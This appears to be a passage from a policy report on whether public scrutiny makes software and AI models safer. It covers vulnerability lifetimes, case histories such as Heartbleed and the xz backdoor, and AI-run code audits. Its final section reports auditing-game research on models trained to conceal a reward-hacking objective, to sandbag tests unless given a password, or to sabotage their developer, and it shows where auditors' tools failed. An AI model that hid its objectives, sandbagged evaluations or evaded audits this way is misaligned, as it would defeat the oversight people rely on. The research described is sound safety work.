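If people remove flaws faster than programmers add them, old software should gradually become safer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether this happens. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, in which case finding and patching them leaves attackers with nearly as many as before.

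Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005 back to the version that introduced each one, and found that 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the flaws in that first version by the end of the period.

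So flaws in a program can become harder to find, which supports the third condition, but this happened slowly. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface, even though the developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study period began. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so fading interest could explain part of the decline.

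Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell in both programs. In newly written code it fluctuated without clear improvement, so the gains seem to have come from repairing old code. The latest releases may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

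In the largest of these studies, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues calculated the lifetimes of 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. They knew the starting date for 1,171 of them. For the rest, they estimated the date by averaging when programmers had last edited the lines around each repair. When they tested this method on the flaws with known dates, it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days, which is small compared with the average of 1,501 days across all the projects.

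| Study | Software | Median vulnerability lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, flaws already present in 1998 | At least 961 days |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | 477 days |
| Shi and colleagues | Firefox, 2011–2020 | 308 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Firefox | 1,082 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Chromium | 585 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Linux kernel | 1,364 days |
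| Alexopoulos and colleagues | OpenSSL | 2,509 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | All vulnerabilities in 11 projects | 1,078 days |

The two Firefox figures differ more than threefold, largely because the researchers dated the flaws differently. Shi and colleagues dated each flaw from the most recent edit to the faulty lines, which they call a conservative estimate, and treated any flaw older than Firefox 4.0 as starting with that release in 2011. The true figure probably lies between the two. Even by the conservative method, a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than seven years and a tenth of the Firefox flaws more than four. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* similarly reports that half of a sample of 3,663 vulnerabilities went unfixed for more than a year.

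Flaw lifetimes in the 11 projects roughly followed an exponential curve, as the discovery model predicts when people find flaws at a steady rate. The average lifetime of 1,501 days corresponds to a combined rate of about 0.24 a year, or a 22% chance that a flaw is found and fixed in a given year. At the illustrative rate of 0.001 per reviewer used earlier, reaching that combined rate would take about 240 independent reviewers. These conversions are rough because the lifetimes include the time needed to write a repair and exclude flaws that nobody has found yet.

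The vulnerabilities that developers fix are also getting older, by about 43 days a year across the whole dataset. The rise was clear for Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, while Firefox and three other projects had no clear trend. The ages of the fixed flaws kept an exponential distribution, so Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it less likely that developers were now adding few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, which would have changed the distribution's shape. But they also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the code as a whole, and that the gap was widening in Chromium, so the oldest parts of some programs may be nearly free of flaws.

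Better tools have not visibly shortened these lifetimes. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails, came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. They are especially good at finding memory errors, yet the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux followed the same trend as those of other flaws. Of the five longest-lived flaws with known dates, four were memory errors in Linux that survived for more than 13 years. Two of those were in the code for USB devices, and testers kept finding old flaws in that code years after they began fuzzing it.

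CVE records probably understate what fuzzers achieve. The fuzzer syzkaller has found more than 3,000 Linux bugs that developers then fixed, and most never received a CVE number. Developers fixed some of these bugs before the next release, which is the best outcome scrutiny can have, but a study of published vulnerabilities will miss those fixes.

Long lifetimes mean that attackers usually have years to look for a flaw. They don't prove that the sixth condition fails, because a flaw that lasts four years does no harm if no attacker finds it. Shi and colleagues found 128 published exploits, or working methods of attack, against the 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities in their data, and 90 against the 263 in OpenBSD. They could not tell how often attackers had used a flaw before defenders knew about it. A patch was almost always available by the time a Firefox flaw became public, which is strong evidence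 that finders and developers can work together well.

### Who finds the flaws

The second condition is easiest to defend for famous projects. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues found that 2,193 different people and organisations had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the programming language PHP, and Mozilla's software, including Firefox.

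About 20% of the reporters submitted 80% of the reports. Reports to Mozilla were the most concentrated, with 22% of reporters submitting 78% of them, and reports to Apache were the least concentrated, with 41% submitting 59%. Someone who reports dozens of vulnerabilities has usually worked hard to find them, so these projects depend a good deal on a fairly small group of reporters.

Between 40 and 90 people a year reported their first vulnerability in Linux, and the same was true of Mozilla. These first-time reporters made up roughly half of each year's reporters. This is perhaps the best statistical evidence in Raymond's favour, since a company relying on a fixed team of testers would have missed these people.

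Probably few of the reporters were ordinary users who had stumbled on a flaw, and only 35% of the human reporters had ever contributed code to any of the four projects. Just 83 of all the reporters had found a vulnerability in more than one project. Of the 67 most productive reporters for Mozilla and Linux, 49 found a clearly different mix of flaws from the project's usual one, often because they concentrated on one kind. Specialists like these are less likely to miss the same flaws as each other.

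A project's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how many people are looking for its vulnerabilities. Surveys can also mislead. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that a large proportion of respondents to an earlier questionnaire by Fang and Hafiz said they had reported many vulnerabilities, although, according to the records, most reporters find only a few. Prolific reporters are probably easier to contact and more willing to reply.

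Around half of the reports came from people who gave an affiliation. Mozilla's own staff found a third of the vulnerabilities in its software, and companies such as Google, Red Hat and Qihoo 360 found many of those in Linux. People would have done some of this work without an employer, but much of it was probably part of somebody's job, which avoids the volunteer's dilemma.

### Paying outsiders to look

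A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws. Netscape started an early one in 1995, and large technology companies now commonly run them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses these programmes to revisit Raymond's claim and finds that new participants keep adding discoveries. This fits the steady arrival of first-time reporters at Linux and Mozilla, and suggests that a programme gains more from recruiting new people than from asking the same ones to look again.

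Estimates of the share of scrutiny due to bounties vary widely. The lower estimates include only vulnerabilities with a confirmed payment, while the higher ones include every vulnerability reported by someone who had ever received a payment.

| Project | Vulnerabilities linked to a bounty |
|---|---|
| Mozilla | 27–55% |
| PHP | 22–33% |
| Apache web server | 6% |
| Linux kernel | 0–2% |

Linux attracted a steady flow of reports with almost no bounties, helped by the many companies that depend on it. A less important project may have no such companies behind it and would need to pay for the same attention itself. It is hard to say whether that money is well spent. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), even organisations that have run programmes for years struggle to quantify the benefits.

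Finding more flaws also creates more work for the people who repair them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports at Mozilla and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Extra developers may have made more repairs possible, or a rush of reports may have attracted more developers. Either way, a project that cannot add developers when reports arrive will struggle to meet the fifth condition, however many outsiders are looking for flaws.

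### What the records leave out

The databases list only flaws that someone has found, so the average lifetimes exclude undiscovered flaws, which may include the hardest to find. The records also omit people who find a flaw and then sell it or use it themselves. Thousands of reports show that many finders do come forward, as the fourth condition requires, but nobody can calculate from them what share of finders do.

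The projects in these studies are also among the most prominent in the world. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn that their findings on reporters may not apply to smaller or newer projects, which cannot count on dozens of new reporters a year. This limits how far the studies support an open-release exemption, because the EU's rule covers obscure and famous models on the same terms. The figures for Linux and Firefox are better read as evidence of what public scrutiny can achieve under favourable conditions.

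The studies of vulnerability lifetimes lack a comparison with closed software. Researchers measured lifetimes from public histories of code changes, which closed products rarely have. Vendors of closed software can also repair a flaw without telling anyone. Schryen could compare published flaws and patches, but had no way to count those that vendors had kept to themselves. Four years is a long time for a vulnerability to survive in public code, but these data don't show whether it would have survived for more or less time if the code had been secret.

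## Old flaws in public code: case histories and AI-run audits

Average lifetimes don't explain why people missed a particular flaw or what made someone notice it. Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor are well-documented cases in open-source software. They became famous because they did serious damage or nearly did, so they illustrate how public review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

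### Heartbleed

On 31 December 2011, the encryption library OpenSSL gained a feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still working. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The code never checked the stated length. An attacker could send a few characters, claim that they filled 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the private key that proves a website's identity.

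Anyone could read the faulty code from then on. Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student, had written it, and one of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed it without noticing the missing check. A large share of the web's encrypted servers relied on OpenSSL, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

Two groups of security professionals independently found Heartbleed in spring 2014, more than two years after the flaw entered OpenSSL's code. Neel Mehta of Google was reading the code line by line, which was possible only because it was public. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon were improving a tool that tests servers by sending them unusual messages, which doesn't require the source code. In 2015, the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer could find Heartbleed in about six hours, so the flaw had survived mainly because nobody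 had run the right test.

OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014, six days after Google reported the flaw. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the web afterwards. They saw attacks begin within a day of the announcement and found none in the earlier network traffic they could check. Most vulnerable sites soon installed the new version, but only about a tenth replaced the certificates whose keys might have leaked. Within days of the announcement, attackers used the flaw to steal about 900 taxpayers' social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency.

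### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. In 2013, its developers accepted a user's contribution that let Log4j look up information on other servers while writing a log entry. But Log4j also ran lookup commands inside the text it was recording, and outsiders often control that text. An attacker could type a command into a search box, and a vulnerable server would fetch a program from an address the attacker chose and run it.

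The code and the original request for the feature were public for eight years. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers explained how attackers could abuse this kind of lookup in Java programs. Apparently nobody who heard the warning checked Log4j and told its developers. Companies had built the library into thousands of products, but the people who maintained it were volunteers with other jobs.

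Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba's cloud security team, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, on 24 November 2021. The Chinese government later suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not also promptly told the authorities. Such penalties could make people who find flaws less willing to report them directly to those who can fix them.

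Details of the Log4j flaw became public on 9 December, before most users had a repaired version. The internet company Cloudflare later traced attempted attacks back to 1 December, so some attackers had at least an eight-day start. The first repair was incomplete, and the developers published three more releases that month. Many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j, because it often came inside another component. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

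### The xz backdoor

Someone deliberately planted the flaw in xz, a free compression tool. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years, largely alone and without pay. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful contributions. Other accounts, probably under the same control, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key take control of the machine through its remote login program.

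All the pieces were public, but Jia Tan had arranged them so that hardly anyone would notice. The malicious program was hidden in files that looked like damaged test data. The script that activated it came only in the release package, not in the code repository, where reviewers normally look. In 2023, Jia Tan had also persuaded Google to turn off a feature in its OSS-Fuzz testing of xz, probably to keep the tests from exposing the backdoor.

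Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in xz about five weeks after its release. He was measuring the database's performance on a test version of Debian Linux and noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions. The backdoor had mostly reached test systems, and there are no known victims.

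The case is good evidence for openness. Freund had no connection with xz, but he could trace an odd delay through several programs, compare the release package with the repository and publish proof that others could check. A customer with a slow closed-source program could have complained to the vendor, but would have found it much harder to show the cause.

Relying on this kind of discovery would still be unwise. Freund noticed the backdoor because it was slow, not because he was reviewing xz. The Linux distributors who packaged version 5.6.0 had missed it, and a more efficient backdoor might well have reached the stable systems that companies run. The project's openness to new contributors had also given the attacker a way in.

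### Funding and paid audits after Heartbleed

Within weeks of Heartbleed, companies that had relied on OpenSSL without paying for it began to fund its security. The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative in April 2014, and firms including Google, Microsoft and Facebook pledged $3.9 million over three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and later commissioned an audit of the library. In 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs fuzzers on important open-source projects.

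The extra attention soon uncovered flaws. In June 2014, OpenSSL repaired one that let an attacker positioned between two computers interfere with their encrypted connection. Masashi Kikuchi, a Japanese engineer, had found it and traced it to the library's first release in 1998. In 2016, Mozilla set up a $500,000 fund for similar work. Its first three audits found 43 bugs, one critical. That same year, an audit of curl, a data transfer tool, found nine vulnerabilities and 14 lesser weaknesses.

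Paid experts also missed flaws. Two separate teams audited OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, and published their results in spring 2017. A few weeks later, Guido Vranken ran a fuzzer on it and found four security flaws that neither team had reported. This fits the theory of diverse reviewers, since using a different method helped more than reading the same code again.

### What AI-run audits found in old code

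Language models allow more systematic checks of how well public review works. When a model finds an old flaw in open code, every earlier reviewer must have missed it or kept quiet about it. These audits count the failures of public review but not the flaws that people caught in time. Like the lifetime studies, they don't compare open code with closed software.

OSS-Fuzz had helped projects fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities by late 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. A fuzzer can test a part of a program only if someone has written code that feeds inputs to that part. Google's team had a language model write more of this code and found 26 more vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenSSL for two decades.

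OpenSSL is a demanding test of machine review because so many people had searched it for flaws since Heartbleed. In late 2025, the security company AISLE searched it again with an AI system. According to the company's account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, the system found all 12 vulnerabilities that the project announced in January 2026. Three had entered the code between 1998 and 2000, and had been missed in the scrutiny after Heartbleed, by the paid developers, and in years of audits and millions of computer-hours of fuzzing. The US standards agency scored one of the 12 at 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

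Google has also built an AI agent called Big Sleep that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* (Techzine, August 2025) covers its first 20 reported finds, which include flaws in widely used programs for handling video and images. In Chrome, whose code is mostly public, Google's engineers used its Gemini model to find a 13-year-old flaw that let attackers escape the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Google had fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined.

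Figures like these don't show what share of flaws the machines found, because nobody knows how many they missed. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, partly solved this by planting flaws in copies of real open-source projects. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% a year earlier. They repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that programmers leave by accident, so the detection rate for ordinary code is probably lower than 86%.

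The systems found real flaws as well. DARPA first announced 18, while Woeste's *Hack to the Future* described 27 that engineers later reproduced. But some projects had already fixed the flaw or did not consider it a security problem, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one that its project had left unfixed. DARPA then offered bonus prizes for work on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities in over 30 open-source and commercial projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

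Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has carried out a much larger audit. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to flag 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Security experts checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

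ThreatCluster's *Forrester Anthropic's Mythos and Project Glasswing* mentions two of the flaws found, which were 16 and 27 years old. The number of projects involved probably matters more to the many-eyes argument than the age of the flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard of its disclosures covered 680 open-source projects by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Studies of Linux and Firefox left open whether less famous projects get any competent scrutiny, and machine audits can now provide some.

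### HAWK

Public review can also miss flaws that lie in a mathematical design rather than in its code. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message is genuine. An international team, including researchers at Leiden University, designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

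Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its advantage over rival schemes.

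Earlier work had given experts a strong hint about where to look. It proved that HAWK could be attacked if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure, but did not establish whether anyone could. The researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this branch of cryptography. One of the two copies of the model working on the decisive idea rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to use it, so one run of a model can succeed where another fails.

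All six conditions held for HAWK. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July, before anyone had deployed the scheme. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Public scrutiny succeeded here, but NIST had organised it by publishing the candidates so that experts could attack them before it chose a standard, and a weak candidate could drop out. HAWK is therefore better evidence for open review before deployment than for releasing something and hoping outsiders will check it.

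### The repair backlog

Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no patch. The Cloud Security Alliance counted the repairs in May. The other figures come from Anthropic's dashboard and from Woeste's account of two teams from the DARPA contest.

| Source of the reports | Flaws | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
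| FuzzingBrain team | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 9 | 36% |

The share of Anthropic's reports with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over that period, the company reported an average of about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

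These figures partly exaggerate the neglect. Many reports are recent, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Some of those will be false alarms, and maintainers may reasonably decide that a few real bugs don't need fixing. The DARPA teams reported far fewer flaws, so their higher shares don't prove that they handled repairs better.

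In other ways, the situation is worse than the table suggests. The table counts a patch as soon as the project releases it, whether or not anyone installs it. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them through that process. It had held back many of the others because it lacked the capacity to report them, so the shortage of human time now delays reports as well as repairs.

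Maintainers also have to sort useful reports from the rest. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledged that AI submissions were overwhelming open-source maintainers and that many generated patches took more time than they saved. In response, Google sends a tested patch with some of the flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds. Its engineers review each patch first, which shifts part of the work from volunteers to paid staff. Staff can make a large difference. Google fixed more bugs in two Chrome releases than hundreds of projects have fixed from Anthropic's reports, although its own employees both found and repaired them.

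A flaw in PHP, the programming language that runs most of the world's websites, shows how a known problem can go unfixed. An outside audit drew attention to it in 2024. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, PHP's security team could not agree on a solution. Each option risked breaking existing programs or creating new weaknesses, and nobody had yet shown that attackers could use the flaw to take over a server. The few developers who understood the code were busy, and work stopped and restarted for months.

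Researchers using AI tools then found this flaw and a related one. The security firm Calif reported both on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found them in their own audits. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) credits an OpenAI model. If several groups of defenders could find the flaws within a few months, attackers with similar tools probably could too.

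PHP's developers released patches on 21 October, ten weeks after Calif's report. By then, Calif had accidentally published a video of its attack, and another company had distributed the patch early, which gave attackers something to study while most users were still waiting. Website owners and governments took hundreds of sites offline. Old versions of PHP get no patch, and researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one.

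### When patches cause trouble

Repairing flaws quickly carries its own risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the NSA's outage to the PHP patches, after which some systems had failed to restart. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance.

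It is unclear how much patching explains the other outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not immediately explain what the fix was for. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that experts considered hurried patching a likely factor. Companies now install some emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, in components that everything else depends on. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

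Most of these patches will never stop an attack. Of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true number is surely higher, and some flaws went unexploited because people patched them. But a company that installs every patch immediately accepts a small risk of failure each time, usually to fix a flaw that nobody was going to exploit. It would do better to patch the dangerous flaws first, if it could identify them.

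### Does cheap machine review rescue the many-eyes argument?

Machine review makes it much easier to meet conditions two and three, which require someone competent to look and to find the flaw. A project no longer needs hundreds of interested experts. In the discovery model, a capable AI system raises r, the rate at which a reviewer finds a particular flaw, and lowers the cost of adding another reviewer. The old flaws that AI found in OpenSSL are strong evidence of this, because people had already searched hard for flaws there.

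The reviewers in these cases were seldom volunteers, though. Anthropic and Google paid for their own audits, and DARPA paid for its contest. The contest systems cost about $152 per task, while the director of research and development at Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or more on Claude and get little for it. Somebody still has to decide that an obscure project is worth the money, and publishing the code doesn't make anyone responsible for that decision.

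Attackers can use the same tools on the same code. Under Anderson's symmetry result, a tool that speeds up both sides equally would leave the balance unchanged, and the delays in repair favour attackers. They have sometimes found flaws first. In 2025, Google said that Big Sleep had discovered a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers had known about, as The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reported. Machine review helped in that case because Google found the flaw before attackers could use it widely, but human reviewers of the public code had not found it before the attackers did.

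Defenders got a head start with Mythos Preview because Anthropic kept the model closed and chose who could use it. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started searching for flaws the same day as maintainers, without waiting for anyone to confirm or report the results. The DARPA teams instead made their systems open source, which gave small projects cheap protection but also gave attackers a ready-made tool.

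Closed software benefits from machine review too. Microsoft can run an AI system on its private code and repair the flaws without ever showing the code to an attacker. Before such systems existed, opening the code was one of the few ways to get more people to examine it. Openness still matters when a vendor doesn't want to audit its code, because outsiders can then do it without permission, as they did with PHP. But a developer willing to audit its own code needs the public's help less than one did when Raymond was writing about Linux.

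The gain is smaller for AI models. The auditing systems found flaws mostly by reading source code, which has no equivalent in a model's weights, or by testing programs whose correct behaviour is fairly clear. Cheaper testing helps with models when testers know what to ask, but it helps the developer at least as much as outsiders, and the developer can use it before release.

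## Experiments and organised red-teaming: what testers find when given access

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so it isn't obvious how much outsiders gain from having access to them. Researchers have studied this with auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can measure how often auditors succeed and which kinds of access help.

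### The search for a hidden objective

Several later auditing games build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the task well, and to conceal this objective so that auditors couldn't simply ask about it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

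Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep something out of its answers may still reveal it when it writes as someone else.

Three successes out of four are encouraging, but four teams are too few to say how often such a search would work. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the exercise to narrow that range, because they now know the answer.

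Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could replay the game many times from the same starting point. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the agents' failures had been independent, there would have been a 43% chance that at least one of four agents found the objective, and a higher chance with more agents. The agents therefore probably tended to miss the same things, or the step that combined their findings sometimes discarded the right answer.

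Interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what a model's internal activity represents, and a tool that let the agent search the training data by meaning were key to winning. Anyone with the weights can use interpretability tools, but the search also requires the training data, so only a fully open release would give outsiders both.

Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models. Anthropic also built an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behaviour. That agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but, as with the software audits, automated testing left people a lot of work, because someone had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

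### Varying the auditor's tools

To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations on AI safety. They made four versions of each behaviour by teaching it through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and by using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

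The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end of a run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
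| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without it, the agent used the same techniques poorly, and never tried the plain-text method in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. A good search strategy therefore mattered much more than the ability to search alone.

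Tools for inspecting the model's internals were less effective. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents, but made little difference if it had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

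The tools often turned up evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool for making models more honest also made them report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

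Despite these results, publishing weights can still help auditors, because the three best techniques need more access than a normal chat page gives. Public chat services usually don't let a user remove the chat format or write the beginning of the model's answer, but someone running downloaded weights can do both. The main benefit of open weights for auditors may therefore be better control over ordinary inputs and outputs, with inspection of the internals a smaller benefit for now.

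### Models that hide what they can do

A model could pass a test for dangerous capabilities that it actually has by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether auditors could detect this.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged: they performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models. The red team could also give the models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

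In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. Coin flips would have got two or three right. The probes did better than conversation alone, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

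In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed, but the final score was still only two out of five because retraining sometimes improved honest models too.

Retraining may be more useful than that score suggests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack only needs to bring the ability out, not prove that the model was hiding it. Anyone with downloaded weights and enough computing power can try this, but users of a closed model need the developer to allow it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform without a password may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for other reasons.

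Detection is much easier when a model doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence of how well the procedure would detect models that had.

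### How much access auditors need

The idea that auditors need more than queries predates most of these games. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box tests depend too heavily on the questions an auditor happens to ask. A developer who knows the questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

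Auditors with white-box access can retrain the model, calculate which inputs will make it fail, and study it separately from the filters around it. Someone using a finished chatbot may not know whether the model or a filter refused a request.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Auditors can use these to trace a problem to its source and decide what to test next. The successful training-data search in Anthropic's replay supports this claim.

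Black-box tests are also valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit requires. Auditors can query any kind of system in the same way, and the responses show how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who studies only a model's internals may find a worrying pattern that never affects its answers.

The games partly support each position. Black-box techniques worked best in AuditBench, but auditors in the sandbagging game did poorly until they could retrain the models. The best kind of access therefore seems to depend on the flaw, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong would benefit from having every kind.

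Giving auditors this access doesn't require publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues propose legal agreements, secure research sites, and systems that let auditors run any procedure on a model without copying its parameters. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most advanced developers to see training processes and governance records and to interview staff. Releasing the weights provides none of this. A closed developer can therefore show a chosen auditor much more than the public learns from an open-weight model.

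Developers of closed models often restrict outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and products, and that developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper assessments. Anyone who downloads an open model can test it and publish what they find without permission. This is a real advantage of open release when the developer would otherwise refuse access.

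### Conditions that favour the auditors

The organisers of these games met the second of the six conditions, that someone competent looks, by recruiting skilled people or building an AI auditor, assigning the work and setting aside time for it. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours, about six weeks of full-time work for one person, and covered only five models. Few volunteers would put that much work into an obscure model.

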